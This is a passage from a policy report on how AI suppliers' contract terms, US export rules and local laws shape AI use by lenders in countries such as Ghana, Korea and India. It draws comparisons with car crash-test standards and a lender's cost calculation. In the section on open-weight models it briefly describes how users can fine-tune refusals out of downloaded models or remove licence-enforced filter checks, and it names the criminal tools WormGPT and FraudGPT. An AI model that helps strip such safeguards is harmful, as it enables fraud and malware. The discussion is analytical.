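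To keep that promise, the operator has to change its own contracts. It will need each large customer to declare its ultimate parent company and whether it rents capacity to others. It will also want the right to cap or end the service if a Chinese company buys the customer. A Malaysian software firm that resells the capacity would have to collect the same declarations from its clients. The American rule then becomes an ordinary clause in a contract between two Malaysian companies, under Malaysian law.

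Earlier rules worked in a similar way. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set conditions for chip sales to China that required the buyer to screen its customers rigorously and prevent unauthorised remote access. Applicants also had to list remote users linked to eight places, including Iran, Russia and Venezuela. Under the November rule, BIS expects data centres as well as exporters to "perform robust due diligence on their customers".

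Ghana is not one of the five countries, so a local operator there could buy chips without the new country licence. A Chinese-owned lender that rented a few servers from it would use far fewer than 760 chips. But the lender's use would count towards the operator's total, and an operator that wanted to avoid the paperwork might turn such customers away. Anthropic's ownership rule already bars the lender from using Claude.

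These clauses are much more likely to be enforced than the human review rule. An operator that breaks them could lose its supply of chips, and its supplier could face American penalties. They show that a flow-down can be effective when a state backs it, but their purpose is to slow Chinese AI development, and they do not protect a loan applicant in Johor or Accra.

### Do foreign users benefit from American checks?

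American officials argue that their caution protects other countries too. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary who met the Indian delegation, said that the United States wanted to release Anthropic's models in a way that was safe for itself and its partners, including for power grids. The argument is strongest for hacking, because a criminal who uses a model to break into banks can attack one in Ghana as easily as one in the United States, and a safeguard that stops him helps both countries. Few importing states have the staff to test a frontier model. If the American government does it, Ghana gets some protection that it would otherwise lack, without paying for the tests.

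Small countries already depend on foreign regulators for medicines. The World Health Organization encourages a practice called *reliance*, in which a small agency uses the assessment of a larger one, such as the European Medicines Agency, instead of repeating all the work. But the small agency still decides whether to admit the drug, and it can read a published assessment that gives reasons. By contrast, Ghana did not make the decision in June and had no explanation of it.

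The June order is a poor example of protection for foreigners. It barred everyone except Americans from using the models, so it treated foreign users as the risk. American organisations that defend critical infrastructure were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. A security team at an African bank had to go without it while attackers could still use other models. More than 100 security researchers objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work.

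It is also hard to tell how much the outcome improved safety. American government testers examined both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong. The new classifier closed one reported gap but mistakenly blocks more requests. Anthropic's wider commitments, such as testing before release and reporting misuse faster, may matter more over time, and if they prevent a serious attack, users everywhere would benefit.

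American checks also focus on American priorities. National security reviewers look for help with hacking and weapons, and have little reason to test whether Claude treats loan applicants in Ghana fairly or resists a fraudster who writes in Twi. These checks may therefore protect a country without its own regulator from dangers that cross borders, but give it almost no protection from domestic harms.

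The US government could use the same power to weaken a safeguard as easily as to strengthen one. The Pentagon had already tried to make Anthropic drop its limits on surveillance, and Lutnick could send his letter without giving public reasons or getting approval from other departments. A future administration might object to a refusal that protects journalists abroad, for example, and an importing state would again have no say in the decision.

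## What happens when buyers can choose products with fewer conditions? Evidence from car safety

A lender that lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 had good reason to look for a model that no supplier or government could switch off. It can download one and run it on its own machines, without the review and notice duties that Anthropic imposes. Carmakers and their customers have made similar choices for decades, because a car costs less to build without airbags. Crash tests show how safe the cars sold in different countries were.

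### Two ways to approve a car

Many countries approve cars under a 1958 agreement, since revised (United Nations, 2016). Its members adopt common technical rules, called UN Regulations, for things like brakes, lights and crash protection. Most members use *type approval*. A carmaker submits a new model to one country's authority, which checks it and declares that it conforms to the relevant rule. The maker then certifies that every car of that model is identical to the approved one. Every other member that applies the rule must accept the approval "without requiring any further testing".

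Suppose France approves a hatchback for its protection in a frontal crash, and Malaysia applies the same rule. Malaysia can't ask for a second crash test. If its officials later find that the cars on sale fall short of the rule, they tell the French authority, which has to get the fault corrected, normally within three months, or withdraw the approval. Malaysia may ban the cars in the meantime. It also has a say in the rules. A new rule fails if more than a fifth of the members object within six months, and any member can decline to apply a particular rule. By contrast, no importing state has a vote on Anthropic's usage policy. WP.29, the UN forum in charge of the car agreement, recorded that Cambodia joined in February 2026.

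Members don't have to keep weak cars out, though. *The 58 Agreement Questions and answers* (2015), from the international carmakers' association OICA, explains that a country applying a UN rule must accept cars with UN approval, but it may also accept cars that meet another standard, or set no legal requirement of its own.

The United States has no type approval. According to the *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, makers certify for themselves that their cars meet the federal standards, and must take "reasonable care" in doing so. If a car falls short, the maker must tell the owners and the regulator and provide a remedy. It may also be fined up to $27,168 for each violation. Anthropic's review rule also depends on self-certification, because the lender alone vouches for its loan officers. American officials can buy a car and test it, but Anthropic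 has no simple way to test a loan desk.

Cars differ even between rich markets. The European Transport Safety Council's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* lists equipment that the EU requires and the United States does not, such as speed assistance and drowsiness warnings. The EU has required automatic emergency braking in all new cars since July 2024. The American rule is stricter, but it applies from September 2029 and faces a court challenge.

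### Same name, fewer airbags

New car assessment programmes, or NCAPs, crash-test cars and publish star ratings from zero to five. Global NCAP, a British charity, tests cars sold in India and Africa, and Latin NCAP does the same for Latin America and the Caribbean. The programmes generally test the most basic version of a car, because makers often charge extra for airbags. All the cars in this table got zero stars for protecting adults or, in Latin America, overall.

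| Date | Model | Where sold | What the basic version lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Suzuki-Maruti Alto 800, Tata Nano, Ford Figo, Hyundai i10, Volkswagen Polo | India | All airbags |
| November 2014 | Datsun Go, Maruti Suzuki Swift | India | All airbags |
| August 2021 | Renault Duster, Suzuki Swift | Latin America | Side airbags; in the Swift, also stability control |
| 2025 | Citroën Basalt | Latin America | Side airbags for the head |
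| December 2025 | Hyundai Grand i10 | South Africa | Side airbags and stability control |
| 2026 | Toyota Starlet | South Africa | Side airbags |

Suzuki sold the Swift in Europe with six airbags and electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid. Global NCAP's *Latin NCAP latest results* reports that the Latin American Swift had two airbags, a lap belt in the middle rear seat, and no stability control as standard. The Latin American Renault Duster lacked the side airbags that were standard on the European version, sold as a Dacia. A door on each car opened in the side-impact test, so both would have failed the UN rule.

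Both cars scored highest for protecting people outside them. The Swift scored 66 per cent for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users but 16 per cent for its adult occupants, and the Duster scored 51 and 29 per cent. Scores in different categories aren't strictly comparable, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. A pedestrian's injuries depend largely on the shape of the front of the car, which is expensive to change for one region and is regulated by European law, whereas a factory can easily leave out an airbag. Similarly, a lab can delete a contract clause for one country more easily than it can change the refusals it trains into a model.

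Buyers outside Europe also get the better version of some cars. Stellantis, the group that owns Citroën, builds the Basalt with four airbags in Brazil and six in India, according to Global NCAP's *Hyundai joins the five star club with the Tucson* (2025). DriveSpark's *Citroen Basalt Scores 0 Star Rating Under Latin NCAP* reports that the Brazilian car got zero stars, while the Indian car got four from India's own programme in October 2024. Some of that gap comes from differences between the two programmes' tests, but the Brazilian car still has two fewer airbags.

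Cars sold in neighbouring countries can also differ in safety. Global NCAP's *Latest Car to Car Crash test demonstrates 'zero star' double standard* reports a crash between a new Peugeot Partner Patagónica bought in Argentina and a new Peugeot Rifter bought in Chile. The Partner, a late-1990s design, had two airbags, and readings from its driver dummy indicated life-threatening injuries. The Rifter had six airbags and protected its driver well. Both cars complied with local regulations.

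South Africa has belonged to the 1958 Agreement since 2001, and its buyers still get weak cars. Global NCAP's *Hyundai falls short with zero star result in Africa* describes an Indian-built Grand i10 whose body was unstable in the frontal test. Hyundai replied that the car met South Africa's compulsory requirements, according to The Citizen's *Hyundai responds to Global NCAP*. That may well be correct, since a zero-star car can meet a country's requirements. Hyundai had announced in October 2023 that it would fit six airbags as standard to every model it sold in India, but a South African who bought an Indian-built Hyundai two years later got two.

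### How India's cars got safer

The first five Indian cars that Global NCAP tested made up about 20 per cent of the country's new car sales. Global NCAP's *Crash Tests Show India's Cars Are Unsafe* reports that three of them, the Alto, the Nano and the i10, collapsed so badly that airbags would have done little to reduce the risk of serious injury. The Figo and the Polo held their shape. Volkswagen stopped selling the Polo without airbags in India as the results came out, and a Polo with two airbags got four stars.

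Global NCAP also assessed the cars against the UN's frontal test, which is run at 56 km/h instead of Global NCAP's 64. All failed except the Figo, which passed only because the dummy's head narrowly missed the steering wheel. India did not yet apply the UN test. Rohit Baluja, president of India's Institute of Road Traffic Education, said many cars that Indian factories built for export already met it, so the makers knew how to meet it.

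Carmakers attacked the tests at first. According to Global NCAP's *SAFERCARSFORINDIA TIMELINE*, Andy Palmer, a vice-president of Nissan, called them "absurd" in March 2014. That November, Nissan's new Datsun Go got zero stars, and Global NCAP's *UN Crash Test Standards Would Make Cars Safer In India* said its body was so weak that fitting an airbag would be pointless. The Indian carmakers' association accused Global NCAP of "scaremongering". Less than five months later, Nissan agreed to use better steel and fit front airbags. Toyota had promised in November 2014 to make airbags standard on all its cars in India, and by June 2015 it reported a 19 per cent rise in sales.

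In 2015 the Ministry of Road Transport and Highways then issued rules that made frontal and side crash tests compulsory for new models from October 2017 and for all models from October 2019. The Ministry of Heavy Industries (2023) describes the tests as technically aligned with UN Regulations 94 and 95. India has not signed the 1958 Agreement, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website on vehicle regulation, so it could copy the rules without having to accept other countries' approvals. It takes part instead in a parallel agreement of 1998. Autocar Professional's *Auto sector faces WP-29 challenge* explains that rules under that agreement need consensus, which gives every country a veto and poorer countries more time to catch up.

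Publicity probably sped up the law but did not cause it alone. A minister told parliament in December 2014 that the government planned crash tests once India had the laboratories to run them. A month earlier, the ministry's top civil servant had called Global NCAP's results "a wake-up call to industry".

India then required one airbag in all cars from July 2019 and two by the end of 2021. In January 2022 the government drafted a rule requiring six, but it postponed the rule and then dropped it in September 2023. According to Autocar Professional's *Bharat NCAP crash safety regime for new cars kicks off in India*, the government had come to believe that its new rating scheme, Bharat NCAP, would push makers to fit six airbags anyway.

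Bharat NCAP is voluntary, so manufacturers can choose not to submit weak cars, and the results look too good. The Ministry of Road Transport and Highways' *Implementation of Bharat NCAP for Vehicle Safety* (2025) reported that 13 of the first 14 models got five stars and the other got four. A few years earlier, Global NCAP had given one star to several Maruti Suzuki models. Participation has grown since, partly because a test costs about 6 million rupees a model in India and 25 million abroad, according to The Pioneer's *Cars will face tougher safety checks from 2027* (2026). By 30 November 2026, 12 of about 18 manufacturers had offered cars for testing, according to an official quoted in IANS's *Bharat NCAP 2.0, PM-RAHAT will advance road safety in India* (2026).

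In October 2026 the government also returned to compulsory rules, issuing tougher crash-test requirements that it will phase in between October 2027 and 2032, according to Hindustan Times' *India's tougher crash tests for carmakers and the Bharat NCAP star rating* (2026).

Export demand did the least for Indian drivers. Many makers sold weaker cars in India than they exported, because leaving out airbags saved them money, although Bradford's account of the Brussels effect might lead one to expect them to sell the same car at home. Publicity worked fastest, though mainly on models that the testers chose to crash. The law took until October 2019 to cover every model, but it bound makers that didn't care about their ratings. Much of this history comes from Global NCAP, which has an interest in showing that its campaign worked, though the dates of the legal requirements don't depend on its account.

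### Used cars

Many drivers in poorer countries never buy a new car. The UN Environment Programme's *Used Vehicles and the Environment* (2020) reports that the EU, Japan and the United States exported 14 million used cars, vans and minibuses between 2015 and 2018. About 80 per cent went to low- and middle-income countries, and Africa received the largest share, about 40 per cent. The programme studied the import rules of 146 countries and rated about two-thirds of them weak or very weak. Dutch inspectors found that most used cars leaving the Netherlands for Africa had no valid roadworthiness certificate.

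Strict import rules change which cars a country receives. Morocco admits only cars that are less than five years old and meet the Euro 4 emissions standard, so it gets newer and cleaner cars. Ghana's parliament voted in 2020 to ban imports of cars more than ten years old, but the government suspended the ban before it took effect.

An older car can be safer than a new one. In 2018 Global NCAP crashed a new Nissan pickup from South Africa into a used 2015 Nissan pickup from Europe, and the driver of the used one would have fared much better. A government that bans old imports therefore needs to consider what people will buy instead, which may be a new car with a weak body or a motorcycle.

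### Models that run without their supplier

Importing countries face the same question with open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that developers lose control once they publish the weights, because they can't see what people do with the model, close an account or take the files back. Khawam thinks export controls can still work, but only at the right points in the supply chain. An order like the one in June would have little effect on a model already on thousands of computers.

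Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

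A delay of a few months hardly matters for reading payslips and judging small loans. However, general scores are a poor guide to how well a model handles a loan file with notes in Twi, so the lender would have to test that itself.

The use of downloaded models in each country is hard to measure because nobody records where a copied file ends up. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, published in January 2026, estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, at two to four times the rate of people in other regions. It put DeepSeek's market share at roughly half in Belarus and Cuba, where American companies mostly don't sell. Microsoft sells competing products, and its estimates cover a service that runs on DeepSeek's own servers. The figures therefore show demand for free Chinese AI in countries that American suppliers serve badly, but not how many businesses run a downloaded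 model.

### What the suppliers' terms require

A customer can escape many duties without downloading anything. Davidson and colleagues, in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, sorted the terms of five suppliers by subject, as they stood in November 2025:

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Extra duties for high-stakes uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | One clause | No |
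| Weapons development | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Surveillance and policing | Yes | Yes | One clause on tracking without consent | No | No |
| Misinformation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

"No" means that the team found no specific clause, though a general ban on illegal activity may still cover some of these uses. Anthropic's terms were the most extensive. Google's covered many subjects briefly, and the team struggled to tell which of its policies applied to Gemini. xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, put its high-stakes rule in one clause that names financial credit. DeepSeek restricted medical and legal advice without professional input but had no rule on important decisions about people.

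The lender in Accra would therefore keep some duty if it moved to Google or xAI, but lose the review rule if it moved to DeepSeek's service. It would also have to argue any dispute in a different place, such as Texas under xAI's terms or Hangzhou under DeepSeek's.

These terms govern people who use the supplier's servers. People who download a model get a licence, which may require much less. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024 under a licence with its own version of the human review rule. The licence banned fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights or create a binding obligation, such as a loan, and anyone who passed the model on had to pass on the ban too. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its next major model, R1, under the MIT licence, which has no such ban and requires little more than keeping the copyright notice.

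Developers of downloadable models ask for less than other developers by some counts but not others. Neumann and Jones (2024), in *PRISM*, sorted the policies that Klyman had collected. For sensitive economic and legal uses, the category closest to lending, developers of downloadable models had 1.46 rules on average and the others had 2.00. For high-risk uses such as threats to national security, developers of downloadable models had more rules, 2.23 against 1.11. Klyman had found more bans in total among downloadable models in the same collection. The two analyses probably classified some developers differently.

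### What a developer can enforce after the download

Once the customer has the model's files, the developer can enforce little of the licence in practice. It has no account to close, and its claim in court would be uncertain because, as Henderson and Lemley argue, copyright may not protect a model's weights. If the developer used the MIT licence, it has almost no conditions to enforce.

Developers can more easily enforce conditions that outsiders can check. Meta's licence for its Llama 3 models required products to display the words "Built with Llama" and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a separate licence. Outsiders can notice a missing label or a company of that size much more easily than a skipped human review.

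Neumann and Jones suggested that a developer could publish its model with separate safety filters and make the licence depend on keeping them up to date. The software would check for updates and stop the model from running if the customer ignored them. This could work for customers who forget to update, but a customer who wants to avoid the filters has the files and can have a programmer remove the check.

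Many buyers rent an open-weight model from a cloud company instead of downloading it, so some contractual conditions still apply. If the lender used such a model through Microsoft's Foundry, Microsoft's code of conduct would still require human oversight and disclosure. But if Microsoft enforced the code, the lender could copy the same model to another provider, which the lender can't do with Claude.

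### One lender's calculation

The lender's loan desk handles 2,000 applications a day, or 50,000 in a month of 25 working days. Under Anthropic's policy it needs about 21 officers to review them. The other figures here are assumptions, chosen to show which costs matter:

- Claude costs 12.5 cents an application.
- A smaller open-weight model runs on one rented graphics chip at $2 an hour, and the lender pays an engineer $2,000 a month to look after it.
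- A loan officer costs $400 a month.

| Monthly cost | Claude, with review | Open-weight model, no review |
|---|---|---|
| Model or server | $6,250 | $1,440 |
| Engineer | – | $2,000 |
| Loan officers | $8,400 | – |
| **Total** | **$14,650** | **$3,440** |

The lender would save $11,210 a month by switching, and three-quarters of that would come from dropping the officers. But a lender that expects no checks can drop them and keep Claude. The duty only gives it a reason to switch if it thinks it might really have to comply. It gains from switching when

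$$(C_c - C_o) + qD > G$$

$C_c$ and $C_o$ are the monthly costs of running the closed and the open model, $D$ is the cost of the duties, and $q$ is the chance that the lender would have to carry them out if it stayed. $G$ is what the better model is worth to it. If Claude's better judgment saved the lender $5,000 a month in bad loans, the condition would be

$$2{,}810 + 8{,}400\,q > 5{,}000$$

which holds when $q$ is above about 0.26. This lender stays with Claude as long as it sees less than roughly a one-in-four chance that Anthropic will make it review its loans.

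Weak enforcement therefore helps suppliers keep their customers. A lab that started auditing loan desks on its own would lose some lenders, careless ones first, to models with no rules. Audits would still protect people who borrow from lenders that need the better model, but other lenders could switch to a downloaded model even if every lab required audits.

The calculation leaves out the drawbacks of switching. The lender takes on security, updates and testing, and it has no supplier to call when something breaks. It also has good reasons to switch that are unrelated to avoiding duties, such as keeping its customers' records in Ghana and protecting itself from another shutdown. If it switched, it would still be subject to Ghana's Data Protection Act of 2012, which lets people demand, by written notice, that a decision significantly affecting them not rest solely on automatic processing.

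### Safeguards that a customer can add or remove

Buying an airbag wouldn't fix a Datsun Go, because the car's body would still collapse in a crash, but a lender can add safeguards to a downloaded model at any time. It can hire the loan officers, tell applicants about the AI and keep records, and none of this depends on how the developer trained the model.

Filters are almost as easy to add. In the design that Neumann and Jones proposed, one small model reads the customer's request and another reads the answer. Each estimates the probability, $p$, that the text is unsafe, and the system blocks it if

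$$p > \tau$$

The deployer sets the threshold $\tau$. If a filter assigns a 0.4 probability of harm to a message shaming a late payer, a threshold of 0.5 lets the message through and a threshold of 0.3 stops it. A lower threshold also blocks more harmless text. The lender in Accra could train such a filter on Twi messages, which an American lab may never do.

Customers can remove safeguards just as easily. Someone who has a model's weights can train it a little further on examples that teach it to stop refusing. Neumann and Jones cite research which found that in some models only about 3 per cent of the neurons were uniquely responsible for safe answers. They also cite WormGPT and FraudGPT, which criminals sold in 2023 to help with malware and fraud. Trained refusals are the safeguard a lab would find hardest to vary by country in a closed model, but any skilled user can remove them from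 an open-weight model. Car safety differs in this respect because few drivers would pay to have their airbags removed, while a fraudster gains from a model that refuses nothing.

A car's buyer is usually one of the people it protects. Toyota could sell more cars by fitting airbags because its customers wanted protection in a crash. The lender buys the model, but human review protects the borrower, so the lender has no such reason to pay for it. Pedestrians are in a similar position to borrowers, and India protected them with a legal requirement that covered new car models from October 2018 and all cars from October 2020.

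Morocco can turn away an old car at the port, but it can't stop an AI model the same way, because a lender can download one from anywhere. A government that wants to protect borrowers has to put the duty on the lender. It can then apply the same rule whether the lender uses Claude, DeepSeek or a model running on its own computers.

A regulator or consumer group in Accra could also borrow the method of Global NCAP, which buys the cars it crash-tests anonymously. It could send lenders loan applications from volunteers who differ only in sex or home district and compare the answers. If refusals arrived within seconds at three in the morning, the lender would have trouble claiming that an officer had read the applications. The test would work even if nobody outside the lender knew which model it used.

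Published safety ratings can lead a company to make its cars safer even where no law requires it. Latin NCAP gave Hyundai's Tucson zero stars in 2022, three later that year after Hyundai added side airbags and stability control, and five in 2025. In South Africa, Toyota was already fitting side airbags to the Starlet by the time its zero-star result came out, according to Global NCAP's *Starless*. Car buyers can compare ratings before they choose, but someone who needs 5,000 cedis by Friday will probably take the loan from whoever offers it. The effect of rating lenders would therefore depend more on whether the Bank of Ghana reads the ratings than on whether borrowers do.

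## Do contract rules lead to local law or take its place?

A lender in Accra that runs a downloaded model owes its applicants only what Ghanaian law requires. The lasting effect of supplier contracts may therefore depend on how they affect that law. If lenders are used to human review because Anthropic's contracts require it, Ghana's parliament may find the same rule easy to pass. Or it may decide that the contracts have already dealt with the problem.

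### Allies for a law, or an excuse not to pass one

A company that pays to follow a rule has reason to want its rivals to pay too. Suppose the lender actually employs the 21 officers that Anthropic's policy calls for, at a total of $8,400 a month. In the earlier calculation, a rival with an open-weight model and no review spent $11,210 a month less. If Ghana required every lender to review its decisions, the rival's advantage would shrink to $2,810, so the first lender should welcome the law. Bradford describes the same incentive as part of the Brussels effect, since multinationals that already follow EU rules lobby for them at home. Contract rules also give officials wording that has already been tried. Anthropic's list of credit decisions that need review would be a fair starting point for a Ghanaian law.

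But a lender that signed the clause and never hired the officers would have to pay the $8,400 for the first time if Ghana legislated, and would probably oppose the law. Nobody outside the lenders knows how many of them comply, so it is hard to say whether the contracts have created more supporters or more opponents. The contracts are most likely to lead to law by creating supporters, and weak enforcement reduces their number.

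Contract rules can also take the place of local law, and this needs no lobbying. A minister with few drafters and a long agenda can point to the supplier's policy instead of writing a statute. If the supplier then drops a rule, as OpenAI did with its early bar on credit decisions, the country has no law to fall back on and no inspectors with experience of lending. A contract change can take 30 days, but a regulator takes years to build.

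The evidence is lopsided, because researchers can count the laws that countries passed but not the ones that nobody bothered to write.

### Copied privacy laws

Graham Greenleaf, an Australian legal scholar, counted 120 countries with national data privacy laws in 2017 and 172 by early 2025. Some of these laws, like Ghana's, are older than the GDPR, but most follow a European model to some degree.

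The Philippines is the closest example of contract rules leading to local law. Its call centres and back offices handled personal data for American and European clients and had to meet the terms of their contracts. The outsourcing industry backed the Data Privacy Act of 2012, which reassured foreign customers and bound local competitors. However, the government did not set up the regulator to apply the law until 2016.

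India passed its data protection law in August 2023, but most of its duties start only in May 2027. Brazil's law, in force since 2020, gives people the right to request a review of decisions made solely by automated means, including credit decisions. Congress wanted a person to do the review, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that requirement in 2019, so a bank can lawfully answer a request with another automated check. Anthropic's policy has a better rule than the statute for a Brazilian borrower whose bank uses Claude, but she can enforce only the statute.

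Kenya's copied data protection law has had some effect on lenders. In 2023 the country's regulator fined Mulla Pride, a company behind two loan apps, nearly 3 million shillings (about $20,000) for using contact details obtained from third parties to send threatening messages. Anthropic's ban on humiliating individuals covers much the same conduct, but it would apply only to a lender that used Claude to write the messages.

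Kenya also shows one way contracts and law can work together. After the country began licensing digital lenders in 2022, Google changed its Play Store terms to require loan apps there to show a central bank licence or proof that they had applied for one. Hundreds of apps disappeared from the store in 2023. Kenyan courts could not easily reach many of the operators, but all of them needed Google, which could shut out those that ignored the Kenyan rule. Anthropic's instruction to follow local law could work the same way, but only where a local law exists and Anthropic checks whether it is followed.

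### South Korea copies a chemicals law

South Korea passed its version of REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, in 2013, and it took effect in 2015. Like the original, it requires companies to register chemicals and supply safety data. As under REACH, foreign manufacturers may appoint a local representative to register on their importers' behalf.

Korean business groups campaigned against the cost of copying the European law, although the first mechanism implies that exporters, who had been dealing with the original since 2007, should have accepted a copy. Korean officials could use the European text, but the pressure to legislate and the votes to do so came largely from a disaster. In 2011 the government linked a wave of fatal lung injuries to disinfectants that families had added to their humidifiers. The products killed hundreds of people, and the best-selling brand belonged to the Korean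 subsidiary of Reckitt Benckiser, a British company.

Korea also had the staff to run the system, and it has kept adjusting the law. The first version required companies to register 510 existing substances by mid-2018. A revision extended registration to every existing substance above a tonne a year, in stages up to 2030. In 2025, after years of complaints from industry, the government raised the threshold for new substances from 100 kilograms to a tonne, the same as in Europe. Copying the European law was still expensive, because Korean companies often had to buy the right to use safety data that European companies had produced for REACH.

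India's crash-test rules developed in a similar way. Carmakers that exported cars able to pass the UN test kept selling weaker ones in India until the law stopped them.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea has gone further in regulating AI than most countries that import it. Its parliament passed a general AI law in December 2024, which took effect on 22 January 2026. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation, lists "high-impact" uses that carry extra duties, including judgments that significantly affect a person's rights, "such as employment and loan assessments". The duties include human oversight, explanation, user protection and record-keeping. The EU has postponed its own duties for credit scoring until December 2027, so Korea's version took effect first.

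The Act has no obvious provisions on suppliers' contracts. None of the article titles published by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) mentions terms of use, and the risk categories resemble the EU's rather than any lab's policy. CCIA (2025), a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked Korea to treat compliance with equivalent foreign regimes as satisfying its disclosure and notification rules. The companies' support was weaker than the first mechanism predicts, because they accepted the duty on condition that Korea did not add to it.

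It is less clear whom the Act protects. The Act puts duties on AI businesses for the benefit of users. Korean campaign groups have complained that the ministry's guidance treats a bank or hospital that simply uses a bought-in AI tool as a user. On that reading, the Act would protect the bank but give the loan applicant little protection. *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* (2026), a law review article, discusses this part of the ministry's rules under the heading "Tweaking Who Protects Whom". *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports that a lawyer at a November conference in Seoul also criticised the Act for leaving unclear who owes which duties, and for its thin procedures for compensating people harmed by an AI that acts on its own. By contrast, Anthropic's review rule explicitly requires the business using Claude to do the checking.

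### A representative in Seoul

Korea's most useful idea for other importing states may be its answer to suppliers that have no office there. The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users, and a foreign AI company without a Korean address must appoint a *domestic representative* if it passes any one of several thresholds. International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, gives the main ones:

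- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million);
- at least one million Korean users a day on average over the last three months of the year.

The representative must have a Korean address and publish its contact details. Its three tasks, according to a lawyer's guide by 이 (2026), *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, are to submit the results of safety measures for the most advanced systems, ask the ministry whether a product counts as high-impact, and support the supplier's safety duties, which includes checking that the documents are accurate and up to date. If the representative breaks the law while doing this work, the Act treats the breach as the supplier's own.

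Enforcement is gentle. A company that fails to appoint anyone faces a fine of 20 million won, about $13,000, whether it is a first offence or a third. For a company at the revenue threshold, that is

$$\frac{20{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.002\%$$

of a year's sales. Fines under the EU's AI Act start at 1 per cent of global turnover for smaller violations, according to The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI*, which for the same company would be 500 times as much. For high-impact systems, Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) explains that a Korean fine of up to 30 million won comes only after a business ignores a formal order to correct the problem. The ministry has also put off most investigations and fines for at least a year, except where a system causes serious harm such as a death.

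By 7 August 2026, only Anthropic had both appointed and registered a domestic representative in Korea. Google was correcting its application, and OpenAI had not finished the process (이, 2026, *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동*). People in the industry thought the companies saw no urgency because they already talked to the ministry informally, and some may have been waiting for a bill that would require companies with Korean subsidiaries to name them as representatives. Korea's privacy regulator had already found 16 foreign companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, using a law firm or another separate company as their representative although they had subsidiaries in the country.

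None of the representative's three tasks involves answering individuals. Korea's Fair Trade Commission, a second agency, has partly filled that gap. On 18 November it told large overseas platforms, including OpenAI, to appoint representatives by 21 January 2027 to handle consumer disputes and official inquiries, according to Lee (2026), in *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*. A ChatGPT subscriber in Korea will then have a contact for complaints, but someone refused a loan by a bank using an OpenAI model is the bank's customer and may still have to go to the bank first.

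*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, urged parliament to drop the size tests and narrow the Act's definition of an AI system. Korea kept the tests and is now making limited changes. 김 (2026) reported in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* that a presidential committee decided on 6 November to amend the Act and existing statutes before writing new ones, and to prepare a separate law for defence and national security, which the Act does not cover. For now, a Korean military customer is bound by the supplier's terms or by whatever terms it negotiates instead.

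### Vietnam and Brazil

Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025 that took effect on 1 March 2026. The law sorts systems by risk, as the EU does, and requires foreign suppliers of high-risk systems to have a contact in Vietnam. If the system needs certification before use, the supplier must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. Systems already running when the law took effect have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 if they are used in health, education or finance. A Vietnamese bank that bought an AI loan tool in 2025 can therefore run it until September 2027 with only its supplier's conditions on AI to follow.

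Brazil's Senate approved a broad AI bill in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies had not voted on it by early 2026. The Senate's text would give people affected by high-risk systems the right to receive an explanation, contest a decision and have a person review it. The last of these would restore, for those cases, the human reviewer that Bolsonaro's veto removed. Fines could reach 50 million reais, or 2 per cent of a company's turnover in Brazil.

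All these texts are visibly modelled on European law. Supplier contracts seem neither to have prompted them nor to have held them back, at least in countries with large markets and experienced ministries. If contracts do take the place of local law, they are more likely to do so in smaller states, which have fewer officials and more reason to use the contracts as an excuse for not legislating.

### What a government can ask for when it buys

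A government can influence contracts without waiting for parliament, most simply by writing conditions into its own purchases. Calixto, who sees procurement as where AI is really regulated in Latin America, wants the terms of public AI contracts to be as open and accountable as regulations. She also wants countries in a region to assess and negotiate suppliers' terms together.

In 2025 a group of procurement experts backed by the European Commission published updated model clauses for public bodies buying AI, based on clauses that the city of Amsterdam developed. The full version requires the supplier to manage risks, keep documentation and logs, accept audits and help the buyer explain individual decisions. Chile's purchasing agency, ChileCompra, worked with Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez on standard bidding documents for data science and AI projects that cover privacy, transparency and discrimination.

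The European clauses leave out liability and governing law because a European city covers these in its general terms. A ministry in Accra would need to settle both among the first things. Under American contract terms, it might have to take a dispute to a court thousands of miles away.

A regulator can also require certain terms in the contracts of companies it supervises. Since October 2023 the Reserve Bank of India has required banks and other lenders to secure audit rights, access for the regulator and an exit plan in their contracts with outside IT suppliers. Suppliers must report security incidents quickly enough for the lender to tell the central bank within six hours of detection. The central bank needs no power over a supplier such as Microsoft, because it can punish a lender that signs a contract without these terms. The EU has imposed similar requirements on its financial firms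 since January 2025.

| Clause | What it would do for a buyer in Accra | Where something like it exists |
|---|---|---|
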